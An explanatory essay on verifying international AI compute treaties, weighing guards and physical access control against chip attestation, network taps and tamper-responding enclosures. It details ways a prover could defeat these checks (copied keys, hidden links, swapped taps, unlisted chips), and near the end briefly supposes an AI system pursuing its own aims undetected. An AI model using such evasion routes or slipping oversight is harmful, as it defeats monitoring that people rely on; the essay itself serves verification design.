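# Physical Access Control as a Precondition for Digital Verification of AI Compute Agreements

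## What digital verification promises and what it takes for granted

An AI compute agreement is a proposed kind of treaty in which states accept limits on how they use the specialized chips that train and run large AI systems. Verification means checking whether each state keeps to those limits. Most proposals for verification are digital, with a remote inspector reading evidence from the chips, the cables between them or a mathematical procedure. Physical access control (guards, locks, cameras, rules about who may touch a machine) is the older method. Because the inspected state normally owns the building where the machines stand, researchers disagree about how much physical control must be in place before the digital evidence can be trusted.

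No such treaty exists yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) placed the international proposals at the conceptual or early negotiating stage, but some drafts are quite specific. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a model treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It would prohibit large-scale training and set up a technical body to check that chips do no prohibited work. If the body could not get enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and on-site inspectors or another approved method would have to keep confirming that they stay off.

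Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the same institute, considers milder rules in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper of June 2026. Developers would report every AI system during and after training, each system would have to pass a standard set of evaluations before being deployed, even inside the company, and certain uses, such as covert influence campaigns, would stay forbidden. So a verifier would roughly have to establish that nobody is running undeclared training and that only approved models are running.

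Chips are the natural focus for verification. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues point out that chips are physical assets and therefore easier to control than the other two ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. A trained model, by contrast, is a long list of numbers, and anyone who holds it can copy it or carry it across a border.

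### Prover and verifier

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from computer security, prover and verifier. The prover, which here owns and runs the data center, makes a claim and tries to show that it is true. The verifier, which is another state or an international body, checks the claim. In a treaty between rivals, each state would be both prover and verifier.

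Cankaya assumes the worst about both the prover and the verifier. The prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies. The verifier is another government colluding with all of its own, and it hopes to use the inspection as cover for stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), code and training data. The risk of theft accounts for much of the appeal of digital checks, because an inspector free to log in and look around would learn much more than whether the prover complies.

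The prover first declares what its chips did. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into four parts. The verifier must check that the declared work happened as described and that it obeyed the rules. It must also check that the known data centers did nothing else on a large scale, which the researchers define as using thousands of high-end chips over several months. Finally, it must check that there are no hidden data centers, which depends more on satellite images, supply-chain records and intelligence services than on anything inside a known building.

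Showing that a known data center did nothing else is hard because an account of its activity that is 99 percent correct could still hide a violation. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) illustrates this with a rough calculation. If a data center has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and the owner diverts one percent of that capacity, the diverted share performs 10^17 operations per second. At that rate it would reach the strict threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, 10^24 operations, in 10^7 seconds, or a little under four months. Real chips run below their rated speed, so it would take longer, though probably not long enough to remove the concern.

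### Three ways of checking from a distance

A chip can supply evidence of what software it loaded. Suppose a company declares that a server only answers customers' questions, using an approved model. The server's chips produce a signed report, called an attestation, containing a fingerprint of the software they loaded. The verifier compares that fingerprint with the fingerprint of the approved software. These reports depend on a secret key and fixed logic in the chip, which together form its root of trust.

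Attestation is usually a feature of a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor designed to protect code and data from the machine's own operator. A TEE encrypts memory, detects changes to it, and attests to what it launched. Cloud customers already use TEEs to keep their data from the company that hosts it, so a treaty could build on existing products. TEEs also reduce performance only modestly. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared the same machine with protection on and off and found that well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3 percent of their speed when running models and 10 to 13 percent when training them. They assumed that the protection works and measured only its effect on performance.

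The second family of checks monitors the cables rather than the chips. It uses network taps, devices that copy or fingerprint the traffic passing through a cable. If a pod (a group of server racks wired together to work as one computing unit) has a single link to the outside world, a tap on that link can turn each batch of traffic into a hash. A hash is a short string that changes completely if a single bit of the traffic changes, and nobody can feasibly recover the traffic from it. The verifier receives only the hashes. They act as commitments, which means they fix the record without revealing it, so the prover cannot later substitute a more innocent version of the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this on every information-carrying wire between a cluster and the outside world.

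A commitment is of little use until somebody tests it, usually by re-computation. The verifier randomly picks the hash of an answer the server gave earlier. The prover feeds the matching question, the model and the settings into an isolated set of computers, which run the model again and release only a short verdict. If the new answer differs from the original, either the declaration was false or the equipment failed, and an investigation follows.

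Cryptographic proof would not need that second set of machines. In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover shows mathematically that a stated model produced a stated output, and the verifier can check this without seeing the model. Gloria Z estimates that such proofs slow computation by several orders of magnitude, and Cankaya treats them as an option for later, once they mature.

None of this is ready for a treaty. Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could verify rules on data-center computation with what existed in 2025, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to find ways around both chip-based and cable-based checks until research makes substantial progress. Ansari graded twenty hardware mechanisms by readiness and found that the ones a treaty most needs are among the least mature. This is partly an ordinary engineering problem,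 but each check also depends on facts about physical objects that the check itself cannot establish.

### One attestation, from the factory to the verifier

The chain begins at the factory, where the manufacturer generates a secret key and fuses it into the chip. In a sound design, the key never leaves the chip. Everything later depends on the physical fact that nobody copied the key, either at the factory or afterwards in the data center. Gloria Z points out that anyone who holds the key can produce a valid report about any software without possessing the chip. This failure is serious because the forged report passes verification.

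The fused key then certifies a second key, which is used for day-to-day signing, and the manufacturer issues certificates that tie both keys to its own master certificate. Without these certificates, the verifier would know only that some key had signed something. At this link, the verifier assumes that each certified key is inside one real chip. A vendor under pressure from its government could certify a key that exists only in a file. Gloria Z calls the origin of keys the hardest part of TEE hardware to accept, and doubts that a treaty could rely only on vendors from a single country. Guards at the data center could not help, because the fraud would happen elsewhere.

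Next comes the measurement. When the machine powers on, code in permanent memory runs first. It loads the next layer of software, which loads the next, up to the application. The hardware keeps a running fingerprint of these layers in a special register. If *r* is the register's current value, *s* the next piece of software and *H* the hash function, a typical scheme replaces *r* with

*H*(*r* ‖ *H*(*s*)),

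where ‖ means that the two strings are joined end to end. The final value depends on every layer and on the order in which they loaded, so an owner who slips in one altered layer gets a different result. The verifier has to assume that the measuring circuits are the ones the designer drew, and that nobody interferes with them while they work. The fingerprint also describes the machine at launch. Whether the software stays as it was an hour later is a further question, and Gloria Z warns that an intruder who gains control of the running system could alter programs after the measurement.

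On an AI server, the chain of attestation has to cover several devices. The general-purpose processor measures its own software, while each AI chip has its own identity and report. On the combined Intel and NVIDIA hardware that Asad and Grunseid tested, the links between the processor and the AI chips carry encrypted traffic, and an AI chip releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds.

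Finally, the verifier requests a report and includes a fresh random number so that the prover cannot replay an old report. The signed reply contains the measurement, the firmware version and that number. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates back to the manufacturer and compares the measurement with the expected value.

If everything matches, the verifier knows that a key belonging to a genuine chip has just signed a statement about approved software. To conclude that the treaty is being followed, the verifier must also make two assumptions. One is that the chip signing the report is the one doing the computing. The verifier can tell from the random number that the report is recent, but not where the chip is or whether it is busy. A genuine chip could sit nearly idle, attesting to approved software, while other hardware does the real computing.

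The other assumption is that no other chip is attached. Gloria Z describes a similar digital problem. An attestation covers only one deployment, so the owner could start a second, isolated one on the same machine that skips all the monitoring. Better chip design might close that gap by making the chip report everything it runs, but it would not help with an unlisted chip in the same rack, because the verifier would not know to query it. The verifier would receive the same hundred accurate reports whether the room held a hundred chips or a hundred and one.

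### The same exercise for a tap

Cankaya considers it close to impossible for rival states to agree on a complex processor that both can trust, so his tap design relies on parts with no logic in them. A splitter made of fused glass fiber sends identical light to both parties, and either side can inspect the splitter under a microscope. The verifier's device computes the hashes. The prover recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic and makes sure that nothing else leaks out, so neither side has to trust the other's electronics.

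Verifiers do have to trust the wiring. Cankaya explicitly assumes that the prover can communicate with a pod only over the tapped link. Cankaya and colleagues likewise limit their stated aim to stopping the covert removal of results through the tapped wires. If there is also an untapped fiber or a hidden radio transmitter, every hash in the record remains correct, but the record is no evidence that nothing else happened. The tap must also be the device that was installed, still in its original place. A substitute could hash a harmless stream of data while the real traffic goes unrecorded.

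Re-computation relies on the same assumptions, because it tests only what the taps captured. It also assumes that its own machines can be trusted, and in Cankaya's design those machines are inside the prover's facility. A verifier can check a zero-knowledge proof without trusting any of the prover's chips, but the proof covers only the computations the prover chose to present, and an unlisted chip produces no proofs.

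### Who can touch the machine, and what happens if they do

The safety of these assumptions depends on who can access the hardware. The engineers who developed trusted hardware were mostly thinking of remote access, which means sending data or commands to a machine over a network. Gloria Z recounts that their opponent was a system administrator with full control of the operating system, and that data centers used cameras and locked cages to guard against the occasional rogue employee. Under a treaty, however, those cameras and cages belong to the party suspected of cheating.

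Supervised physical access means that a person handles the hardware while the other side watches. Arms-control inspectors have long worked this way; Baker and colleagues note that representatives of the host country accompany them continuously. The roles would be reversed if a prover's technician replaced a failed board while the verifier's guard watched. Unsupervised physical access means having enough time alone with the hardware to open, rewire, replace or add to it. The owner of a data center has this access by default, and may have had it for years before signing an agreement. Gloria Z considers it comparatively easy for a state to extract a TEE's keys under such conditions, and laboratory tests bear directly on that judgment.

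Hardware can have some built-in protection, in three forms that people often confuse. Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to alter, like a safe with thick walls. Tamper-evident hardware may be easy to alter, but altering it leaves a trace, as with a numbered seal on a door. Tamper-responding hardware erases its secrets or disables itself when it detects an intrusion.

Tamper-resistant, tamper-evident and tamper-responding hardware make different demands on people. Tamper resistance delays an attacker, and the verifier has to guess how long a national laboratory would need to defeat it. A broken seal is useful only once someone inspects it, which is why Baker and colleagues, who require chips to be at least tamper-evident, also call for random inspections. Ansari thinks evidence of tampering is the right standard for a treaty anyway, and compares it with the practice of the International Atomic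 Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. This argument works against a covert adversary, a party that will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. Cheating is no longer worthwhile for such a party once the probability of detection multiplied by the harm from exposure exceeds the expected gain. Tamper-responding hardware works without an inspection, and several designs for self-protecting AI chips are based on it, though they are still at the research stage.

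Sending inspectors into the building is the obvious way to settle the rest. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods lists inspectors who count chips, examine them for tampering and set up cameras, and notes that this requires a tighter and more detailed agreement among the participants. States may refuse inspectors access to the facilities where inspection matters most. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contemplates more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at the more sensitive facilities.

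Guards at a site cannot stop a distant vendor from certifying a false key, and protecting one chip reveals nothing about an unprotected chip in the next rack. Between these two limits, most of the dispute is about which physical facts can be secured without people controlling who reaches the hardware. The facts in question are whether a key stays secret in its owner's building, whether the chip that signs is the one that does the work, whether a tap is still the one installed, and whether every cable passes through a tap.

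## The case that physical control must come first

Cankaya calls physical security a prerequisite in the summary of his working paper. Guards, access rules and inspections must ensure that devices are correctly installed and wired. Seals, signing keys and physically unclonable functions (circuits whose tiny manufacturing irregularities serve as a fingerprint) can help, but he will not rely on them alone to defend against tampering and counterfeits.

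His reason is that researchers are still looking for ways to reveal tampering without a guard, and he thinks full assurance is unlikely in the near future, "if ever", against a highly capable opponent whose abilities the verifier does not fully know. He therefore assumes that cameras, sensors "or even vetted guards of diverse backgrounds" watch the system for as long as it is in use. This is in slight tension with his other design goals, which are to eliminate manual inspection where possible, keep the system's cost under 10 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors (ideally under 1 percent), and have it ready in weeks or months. He seems to include guards because he sees no way to avoid them.

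### From signals to guards

Cankaya mostly states the requirement without deriving it. His paper and the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues support an argument for it, which is roughly as follows.

1. A remote verifier receives only signals, such as signed reports, hashes and the results of re-computation.
2. A signal is evidence about a building only if certain physical facts hold. The device that sent it must be the one the verifier has in mind (identity), its cables must run where the verifier believes they run (wiring), and no unrecorded device may be doing the same kind of work (completeness).
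3. Anyone with unsupervised access to the hardware can change its identity, wiring and completeness, and the owner has that access by default.
4. So somebody who answers to the verifier must control, or at least watch, who reaches the hardware.

A verifier sees only signals, but some signals carry information about physical facts. No message travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a question very quickly cannot be very far away. Cankaya considers a related test, in which the verifier asks a server about randomly chosen contents of its memory and times the answer. A server reading its own memory needs roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another machine takes one or two microseconds. In principle, the delay would show that the data is somewhere else. To his knowledge, nobody has yet demonstrated this between two servers, and the verifier would need its own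 clock close to the machine. That clock would be in the owner's building, where the owner could replace or rewire it like any other device there.

Cankaya expects that an attacker who cannot break a well-made network tap from outside will turn to the supply chain, the construction work or the installed hardware. An owner with such access could practice in secret on a replica of the verification system and use only the attacks that worked reliably. The attack would still be difficult, because the verifier would notice if a disabled tap stopped sending hashes. The owner would therefore have to make the hardware produce plausible hashes that hold up under later audits.

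Harack and colleagues describe a digital defense against this kind of interference. The verifier sends cryptographic questions to each device every few seconds, which leaves the owner little time to modify it unnoticed. But they warn that AI chips break down often enough that a missing answer is poor evidence of tampering, and the defense fails if the owner has already copied the device's secret key. To prevent such copying, they suggest verifying the supply chain and installing the hardware in front of inspectors, so the digital check would still depend on physical oversight.

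Adding more monitors may be the best alternative to guards. Harack and colleagues propose measuring electric power, heat, sound and vibration as well as network traffic, with a separate root of trust for each stream of data. Any one stream might expose an intruder, so each addition makes a physical attack more complicated, which would probably deter some attackers. But all the monitors would be inside the building they monitor, and the researchers do not claim that layering solves the problem by itself. In one of their schemes, gateways at the edge of the data center and at each pod record the same traffic, so a purely digital attacker would have to defeat at least two roots of trust. They note that the guarantees are "drastically weakened" if the attacker has physical access.

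### Whose guards

In a commercial data center, the operator pays for the guards. The operator and the cloud customer both want to keep thieves away from the machines, so the customer benefits from the guards' work without controlling it.

Under a treaty, the operator's interests no longer match those of the verifier, who relies on the guards. A guard employed by the prover would turn away intruders but admit the prover's own technicians, including any there to install a hidden link. Good ordinary security could even make things worse for the verifier by keeping out people who might notice a violation.

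Hiring a local security firm would not help either, because Cankaya assumes the government colludes with all its domestic companies. He does not say who should employ the guards, but on his assumptions, guards who answer only to the prover give the verifier no additional evidence, however well they do their work.

The prover also has reason to worry about who guards the building. Cankaya lists compromised inspectors and guards among the ways a malicious verifier could steal secrets, and suggests that the prover insist on teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya recounts expert discussions that treated physical access to sensitive components as a key challenge on both the prover's and the verifier's side.

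Protection against the verifier has to be strictest in the room where the two parties re-run selected computations, because the verifier's own programmable computers handle the prover's confidential data there. Cankaya thinks a leak of even a few bits could matter. The room could be as small as three racks, so the parties could guard it more carefully than would be practical for a whole data center.

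### What to watch, what to sample and what never to trust

Cankaya's assumptions about physical security cover three kinds of things: those the parties monitor continuously, those they occasionally inspect in random samples, and those a party never trusts even after inspecting them.

Continuous monitoring covers the people who enter or leave the data center and the devices they interact with inside, whether for inspection or maintenance. It also covers the facility's perimeter and the cabling of the verifier's taps and other sensors. The verifier's sensors monitor the prover's servers for suspicious radio or acoustic signals. To protect the prover's secrets, these sensors send the verifier nothing except an alarm when they detect a violation.

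Random inspection covers the analog components the system depends on, including the optical parts that control where data can flow. Both parties check that the verifier's analog sensors behave as specified. Inspectors also check whether the prover, the verifier or someone else made a given device, such as a tap or a computer in the auditing room. They also examine any anti-tamper seals on the equipment.

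A party should never trust chips or software from outside its control. This includes any semiconductor device for processing information that the party's own country did not fabricate and assemble. It also includes any program that the party did not produce domestically, unless mathematical methods can verify it. An American verifier would distrust a Chinese processor even after American experts had examined it, and a Chinese verifier would likewise distrust an American one.

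Cankaya does not explain the sorting, but much of it makes sense given how long each violation would stay visible. A technician could move a cable, use it overnight and put it back before the next inspection. An altered splitter is more likely to remain in place for an inspector to find, provided that nobody can swap it for a good one first, which the visitor log rules out. Inspecting a splitter in March provides evidence about its condition in April only if nobody has reached it in between, so much of the value of random inspections depends on continuous monitoring of access.

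These lists are tentative, and no test supports the choice of what to watch and what to sample. Cankaya calls them assertions based on his research and conversations with security experts, and he describes the part of the paper containing them as under-developed.

### Why the guards leave the silicon alone

Cankaya has guards check wiring but not the inside of chips, because inspection cannot establish whether a chip is free of malicious circuits. He cites researchers who built a malicious circuit by altering only the dopants, the impurities that give regions of silicon their electrical properties. They added no components and left the layout unchanged, and the alteration was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

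Arms-control researchers have faced the same difficulty for about three decades. According to Cankaya, they have tried to build electronics that both parties to a nuclear treaty could trust, but have failed with anything beyond extremely minimal chips. One review he quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

Harack and colleagues come to a similar conclusion about advanced AI chips, which contain tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. They know of no way to image such a chip without destroying it. An inspector could in theory reconstruct the design by photographing each layer and then stripping it off to expose the next. Even if the inspector found nothing wrong, that would not verify any other chip, because nobody knows how to prove that two such chips are identical. Simpler chips with a single layer and larger features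 are easier to examine, but they perform considerably worse.

In Cankaya's design, each party therefore relies on devices it built itself and compares their outputs with the other party's. Without the guards, the prover could secretly replace the verifier's tap with an imitation. The two sets of hashes would then match, but the comparison would be meaningless because both sets would come from the prover.

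This division of labor is not entirely clean. To tell whether a tap is the verifier's own or a careful copy, an inspector needs to know what is inside it, and Cankaya does not say how the inspector would find out. Watching the tap from the day it is installed largely avoids the problem, because the verifier then only has to know that nobody has exchanged the device. A guard can establish this much more easily than an inspector with a microscope can.

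### "Nothing else is connected"

Completeness is the hardest of the physical facts to establish because, as Harack and colleagues explain, it requires showing that something does not exist. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, much as it can prove that it has nuclear weapons by detonating one. To prove that it lacks the capability, it would have to rule out every place where the capability might be.

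The same difference appears inside a building. To show that a tap is connected to a pod, the prover can point to the tap and let the inspector follow the cable. To show that the pod has no other connection, Harack and colleagues say, the prover must first account for the main network cables, then convince the verifier that no other hardware in the building can send signals out and that nobody could feasibly bring in more hardware unnoticed. This gets harder as components shrink, because a small transmitter can be hidden in more places and delivered in more ways. Harack and colleagues mention small drones as one possible way.

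Miniaturization probably helps conceal communication links more than computing power. Large-scale undeclared training would need many chips, plus electricity and cooling, all of which are hard to hide in a room that inspectors visit. A radio module or an extra fiber is much easier to overlook and might be enough to send out the results of forbidden work done on declared chips.

Random sampling helps less here than one might expect. If a fraction *p* of the devices has a flaw and inspectors examine *n* of them, the probability of finding at least one flawed device is

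1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*,

assuming that each examination reveals a flaw where there is one. Cankaya calculates that 300 checks would expose a flaw rate of 1 percent about 95 percent of the time. If only one device in 10,000 has been altered, however, the same 300 checks would find it about 3 percent of the time. Harack and colleagues warn about this case. Random inspection can constrain a cheater who has to modify a lot of hardware, but it cannot provide security if a single modified device inside a protected group of chips is enough to defeat the system. And a device that appears on no inventory is not in the sample at all.

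Even so, Harack and colleagues are fairly hopeful about proving that a data center contains particular hardware "and no other hardware". They point to nuclear arms control, where states have monitored buildings, equipment and personnel extensively. Inspectors would first check the building's design and the identity and connections of its hardware. The parties would then monitor the entrances and the people who use them. Inspectors would return when the prover wanted to change equipment, when the verifier requested a special inspection, or at random times.

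This fits with the researchers' warning about small devices because it replaces most of an endless search with bookkeeping. If inspectors have established what was in the building at the start, then

hardware now = hardware at the start + arrivals − removals.

When access is controlled, the verifier has to search the whole building thoroughly only once and then keep a reliable record of what crosses the boundary, instead of searching every day for something that might not exist. Without that record, the first search quickly loses its value, which is perhaps the best reason to control access and not merely inspect.

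The bookkeeping can be no more reliable than the first search, and Cankaya's paper leaves a large gap here because it assumes a system that is already installed and running, and treats the specification of a secure setup as out of scope. His open questions include how to install the taps securely and even how to power them. If an owner built a hidden link into the walls before the guards arrived, the guards would not catch it by checking what is brought in.

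Harack and colleagues nevertheless rely on the same kind of control as Cankaya. They describe four ways to create a digital perimeter, including complete disconnection from outside networks, verification of all traffic, and compulsory encryption of everything that crosses the boundary. All four depend on somebody having checked the hardware inside, controlling personnel access, and being able to keep new hardware out. This agreement carries some weight, since the Oxford report is generally optimistic about digital verification. However, the two works are not entirely independent, because Aaron Scher of MIRI co-authored the report and gave feedback on Cankaya's draft.

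### Objections from readers of the draft

Cankaya published his paper as a working draft and cited Cunningham's law, the adage that the fastest way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. Most of the objections in the comment thread under version 0.2 are about what could still go wrong if the guards did their job, and don't dispute the need for physical control.

One reader pointed out that the system cannot withstand a government and its companies colluding to build data centers that the verifier does not know about. The reader argued that both sides need, at a minimum, a way of tracking chips that they can trust. Cankaya agreed and called the problem very important but out of scope. He thought the solutions would be more political than technological. This is the completeness problem at the scale of a country, where there is no single entrance to monitor.

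Another reader feared that monitoring would drive work into such places. Exact re-computation requires every part of the software to behave identically each time. The reader expected this to make monitored hardware slow and expensive, which would give both honest and dishonest users a reason to go elsewhere. Cankaya answered that identical results are already normal when companies run finished models, and that he had tested this himself. The reader accepted this for running models but not for training them.

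Training spread over several data centers raises another problem, because a guard at one building cannot protect a cable that runs to another. Cankaya called this a tricky edge case and suggested treating each cluster as an island, with random sampling of the traffic on the optical links between them. He also expects future clusters to be large enough that developers will not need to train across several sites, but the problem remains if he is wrong.

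False alarms drew the most persistent criticism. The software that screens for forbidden uses will sometimes flag innocent work. A cheater could trigger few enough alarms to blend in with these errors, and the verifier could grow used to dismissing them, which would weaken deterrence. Cankaya acknowledges in the draft that a technical mismatch could come from either cheating or malfunction, and asks for an agreed procedure for escalating investigations. Physical records could help a little in telling the two apart, for example by showing that someone opened the rack the night before. They would not help with a forbidden request sent through the approved connection to an approved model.

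One reader made two further comments that did not concern physical access. The first was a suspicion that the prover would have too much influence over how the system samples and labels evidence, though the reader did not see exactly how the prover would exploit this. The second was that both adversaries in the draft are groups of people. An AI system pursuing its own aims through permitted channels could produce accurate hashes and correct re-computations, and guards at the door would not detect it. The prospect of being caught also might not deter it as it would a government.

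### Which agreements need guards

The argument for guards applies only where the verifier depends on signals from hardware in the owner's building. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods of detecting unauthorized training or data centers by what they require. Some, called national technical means, need little or no access to the suspected country. Others need that country's approval or special rules for advanced hardware. Satellite photography doesn't depend on guards, but it provides much less information than signals from the hardware. Harack and colleagues note that a photograph can show a data center's approximate size but not what its chips compute, since the same hardware can do both permitted and forbidden work.

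The owner's capabilities also matter. Cankaya assumes opponents with the most advanced offensive cyber capabilities in the world. A government checking a company on its own territory has an easier task, because it can send the police, and the company cannot count on a national laboratory to help it open a chip unnoticed. Attestation with seals and occasional inspections might be adequate there. Commercial protections suit that setting better, because Harack and colleagues report that NVIDIA did not intend the confidential-computing features of its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

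The need for physical control also depends on how much a violation would matter. States accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because, as Harack and colleagues recount, the great powers thought covert violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security. A modest AI agreement might be able to rely on evidence from unguarded buildings for the same reason. An agreement to stop or slow the development of the most powerful systems probably could not, since one successful violation might be worth a great deal to the violator.

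Even for such an agreement, the argument does not show that the guards must be human. Cankaya is ambiguous about this, because he lists cameras, along with seals, among the measures that help but fall short of full assurance, and later lists them among the means of physically monitoring the system. A camera in the owner's building is itself a device that sends signals, and the owner could replace it or feed it false pictures. Either people have to watch the cameras too, or some devices can protect themselves well enough for the verifier to rely on them, in which case it is harder to explain why a chip never could.

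The premise most open to revision is therefore the forecast that tamper protection will not be good enough. If a chip reliably destroyed its keys when someone opened it, its identity would be secure without a guard, but this would not settle the questions about wiring and completeness.

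## The case for hardware that protects itself

A chip that destroys its keys when someone opens it would replace only part of what a guard does. The most ambitious plan for doing the rest in hardware is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, much simpler processor that checks what the AI chip does and reports on it. The enclosure would sense any attempt to open it and wipe the secrets inside. David "davidad" Dalrymple, a co-author, came up with the original concept, and ARIA, a British public research funder, commissioned the work.

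Perhaps the best argument for building protection into the chips is that it would stay with them after guards and inspectors had left. A state that decides to break a treaty openly can expel every inspector in a day and keep the chips. Built-in protection would also stay with chips in transit or in storage.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish verification from binding promises about future use. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verification, because a state that no longer cares about being caught has no need to fake its reports. To make a promise about future use binding, the device must disable itself before its owner can remove the restrictions.

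### Inside the enclosure

The manufacturer would put the AI chip, its memory and a simpler processor, called the guarantee processor, in one enclosure. In the stronger versions, data and instructions can reach the AI chip only through the guarantee processor.

Before a job starts, the owner declares which devices will send data to which. Each guarantee processor generates a random key for its outgoing data and sends that key, encrypted, only to the approved recipients. An undeclared machine on a hidden cable would receive the data but could not read it. This partly solves the wiring problem without anybody tracing cables. However, an AI system must eventually release its answers in readable form, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that their devices cannot track what happens to those answers afterwards. One compromised device would also expose the keys of every device that sends it data.

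During the job, the guarantee processors issue signed receipts. If three devices contribute *X*, *Y* and *Z* operations to a trained model, they can combine their receipts into a statement that the model took *X* + *Y* + *Z* operations, and then into a vaguer statement that it took fewer than some limit *L*. The verifier sees only the vaguer statement. An owner can also use receipts to show that the chips did no undeclared work, by showing that all the declared work and idle time add up to the chips' capacity.

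Such accounting covers only chips in enclosures. To deal with the rest, Petrie and colleagues propose monitoring the factories that make advanced chips and registering every powerful chip. They also propose monitoring the production of guarantee processors and enclosures. Their plan would still need physical control, but much of it would move from the data center to the factory. That could still be worthwhile, since there are far fewer advanced chip factories than data centers.

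Sensors monitor the enclosure throughout its life. One type measures the electrical resistance or capacitance of a fine conductor that winds through the walls. Cutting or drilling into the conductor changes the reading. Another type sends radio waves around the interior and measures their reflections. Others can detect unusual temperatures, voltages, radiation or laser light. A battery keeps the sensors running when the external power is off. Several sensors can each trigger the response on their own, so an attacker cannot succeed by defeating just one.

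The basic response is to erase secrets, including the key that signs the receipts. An optional second response disables the AI chip permanently. Petrie and Aarne describe charged capacitors that would overload the circuits, and antifuses, which are tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently. Capacitors would suit existing chips, while antifuses must be part of the original design. The response circuit is separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely.

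Erasing a chip's key protects the verifier from false reports, because the chip can no longer sign them. But the chip may still compute, and an owner who wants extra computing power for secret training has little need for its signature. Only disabling the chip keeps it from being used as an unlisted chip.

Another version needs no battery because it derives the key from physical irregularities in the enclosure, so breaking the wall destroys the key. But deriving the key can take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so Petrie and Aarne would combine this version with active sensors. Destroying the key would also disable the chip only if the key unlocked something the chip needs, such as its firmware. A single employee of the manufacturer could make every opened chip usable again by leaking that firmware.

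### An AI chip that nobody has to trust

In ordinary attestation, the report comes from the same complicated, proprietary chip whose behavior is in question. A FlexHEG encloses the AI chip but doesn't require the verifier to trust it. The guarantee processor treats the chip as a black box, records what goes in and out, and recalculates a sample of its work. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving the guarantee processor enough computing power to double-check one of the 192 computing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, or about half a percent of the chip's capacity.

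If the guarantee processor is separate from the AI chip, the verifier has to examine a much smaller and slower device. Its designers could publish the whole design without revealing NVIDIA's trade secrets, and could use the device with AI chips from different makers. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) judged in their interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, that a separate processor is easier to audit and trust than one built into the AI chip, especially for governments with little insight into the supply chain. However, somebody could divert AI chips before the factory adds the guarantee processors, and those chips would have no restrictions. To prevent this, the designer could cryptographically pair each AI chip with one guarantee processor so that the chip cannot run without it.

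Encrypting all the traffic costs some performance. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations per byte and compare this with NVIDIA's H100 chip, which can perform 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations per second. The share of the chip's computing power needed for encryption is then roughly

75 × (bytes per second) ÷ (1.98 × 10^15).

This comes to about 3 percent for the fast links between neighboring chips, 0.5 percent for the slower connection to the wider network, and 11 percent for traffic between the chip and its memory. The last figure is a good reason to put the memory inside the enclosure, where its traffic needs no encryption. The estimate leaves out delays, and Ansari notes that nobody has published how much performance is lost in total when all of a chip's traffic passes through another processor.

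Petrie has also proposed a design with no enclosure. As Ansari describes it, the manufacturer would scatter thousands of small locks across the AI chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many locks, but each one is physically exposed. The verifier would also again have to trust something inside a proprietary chip.

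### The precedent in banking

For decades, banks have kept the keys for checking card PINs and authorizing payments in hardware security modules, small sealed computers that do the cryptography internally without exposing the keys to the bank's other computers. A dishonest employee who can touch the module should still be unable to extract its keys. A treaty would require roughly the same protection of an AI chip.

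The American standard for such modules, FIPS 140-3, has four levels of physical security. Level 1 requires only production-grade components. Level 2 adds tamper evidence, such as seals or special coatings. At level 3, the module needs a strong enclosure and circuits that erase its secrets when someone opens a cover, and any ventilation holes must keep out probes. Level 4 requires an envelope around the entire module that detects intrusion from any direction, even when the external power is off. It also requires protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages.

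In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices certified to level 4, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them. Researchers at Cambridge extracted a key from an older IBM module, but they exploited its software and left the enclosure intact. This is a good record, but it is weak evidence that the devices would withstand an attacker with the resources of a state. A national laboratory could buy dozens of modules and ruin most of them while practicing, and it would have no reason to publish a success.

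### Heat and repairs

A security module uses little power, so its maker can seal it in solid material. NVIDIA's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, which have to get out through the same barrier that keeps tools from getting in. For a solid wall, the temperature difference between the inner and outer surfaces is

Δ*T* = *qL* / (*kA*),

where *q* is the heat flow, *L* the thickness of the wall, *k* its thermal conductivity and *A* its area. Petrie and colleagues worked this out in 2024 for a 700-watt chip of 820 square millimeters behind two centimeters of copper, and got about 42 degrees Celsius. A 10-watt module of the same size would have a difference of only 0.6 degrees. The chip could survive the extra 42 degrees if the outside stayed at room temperature, but copper conducts heat extremely well, and a real enclosure would also contain sensors and joints that do not.

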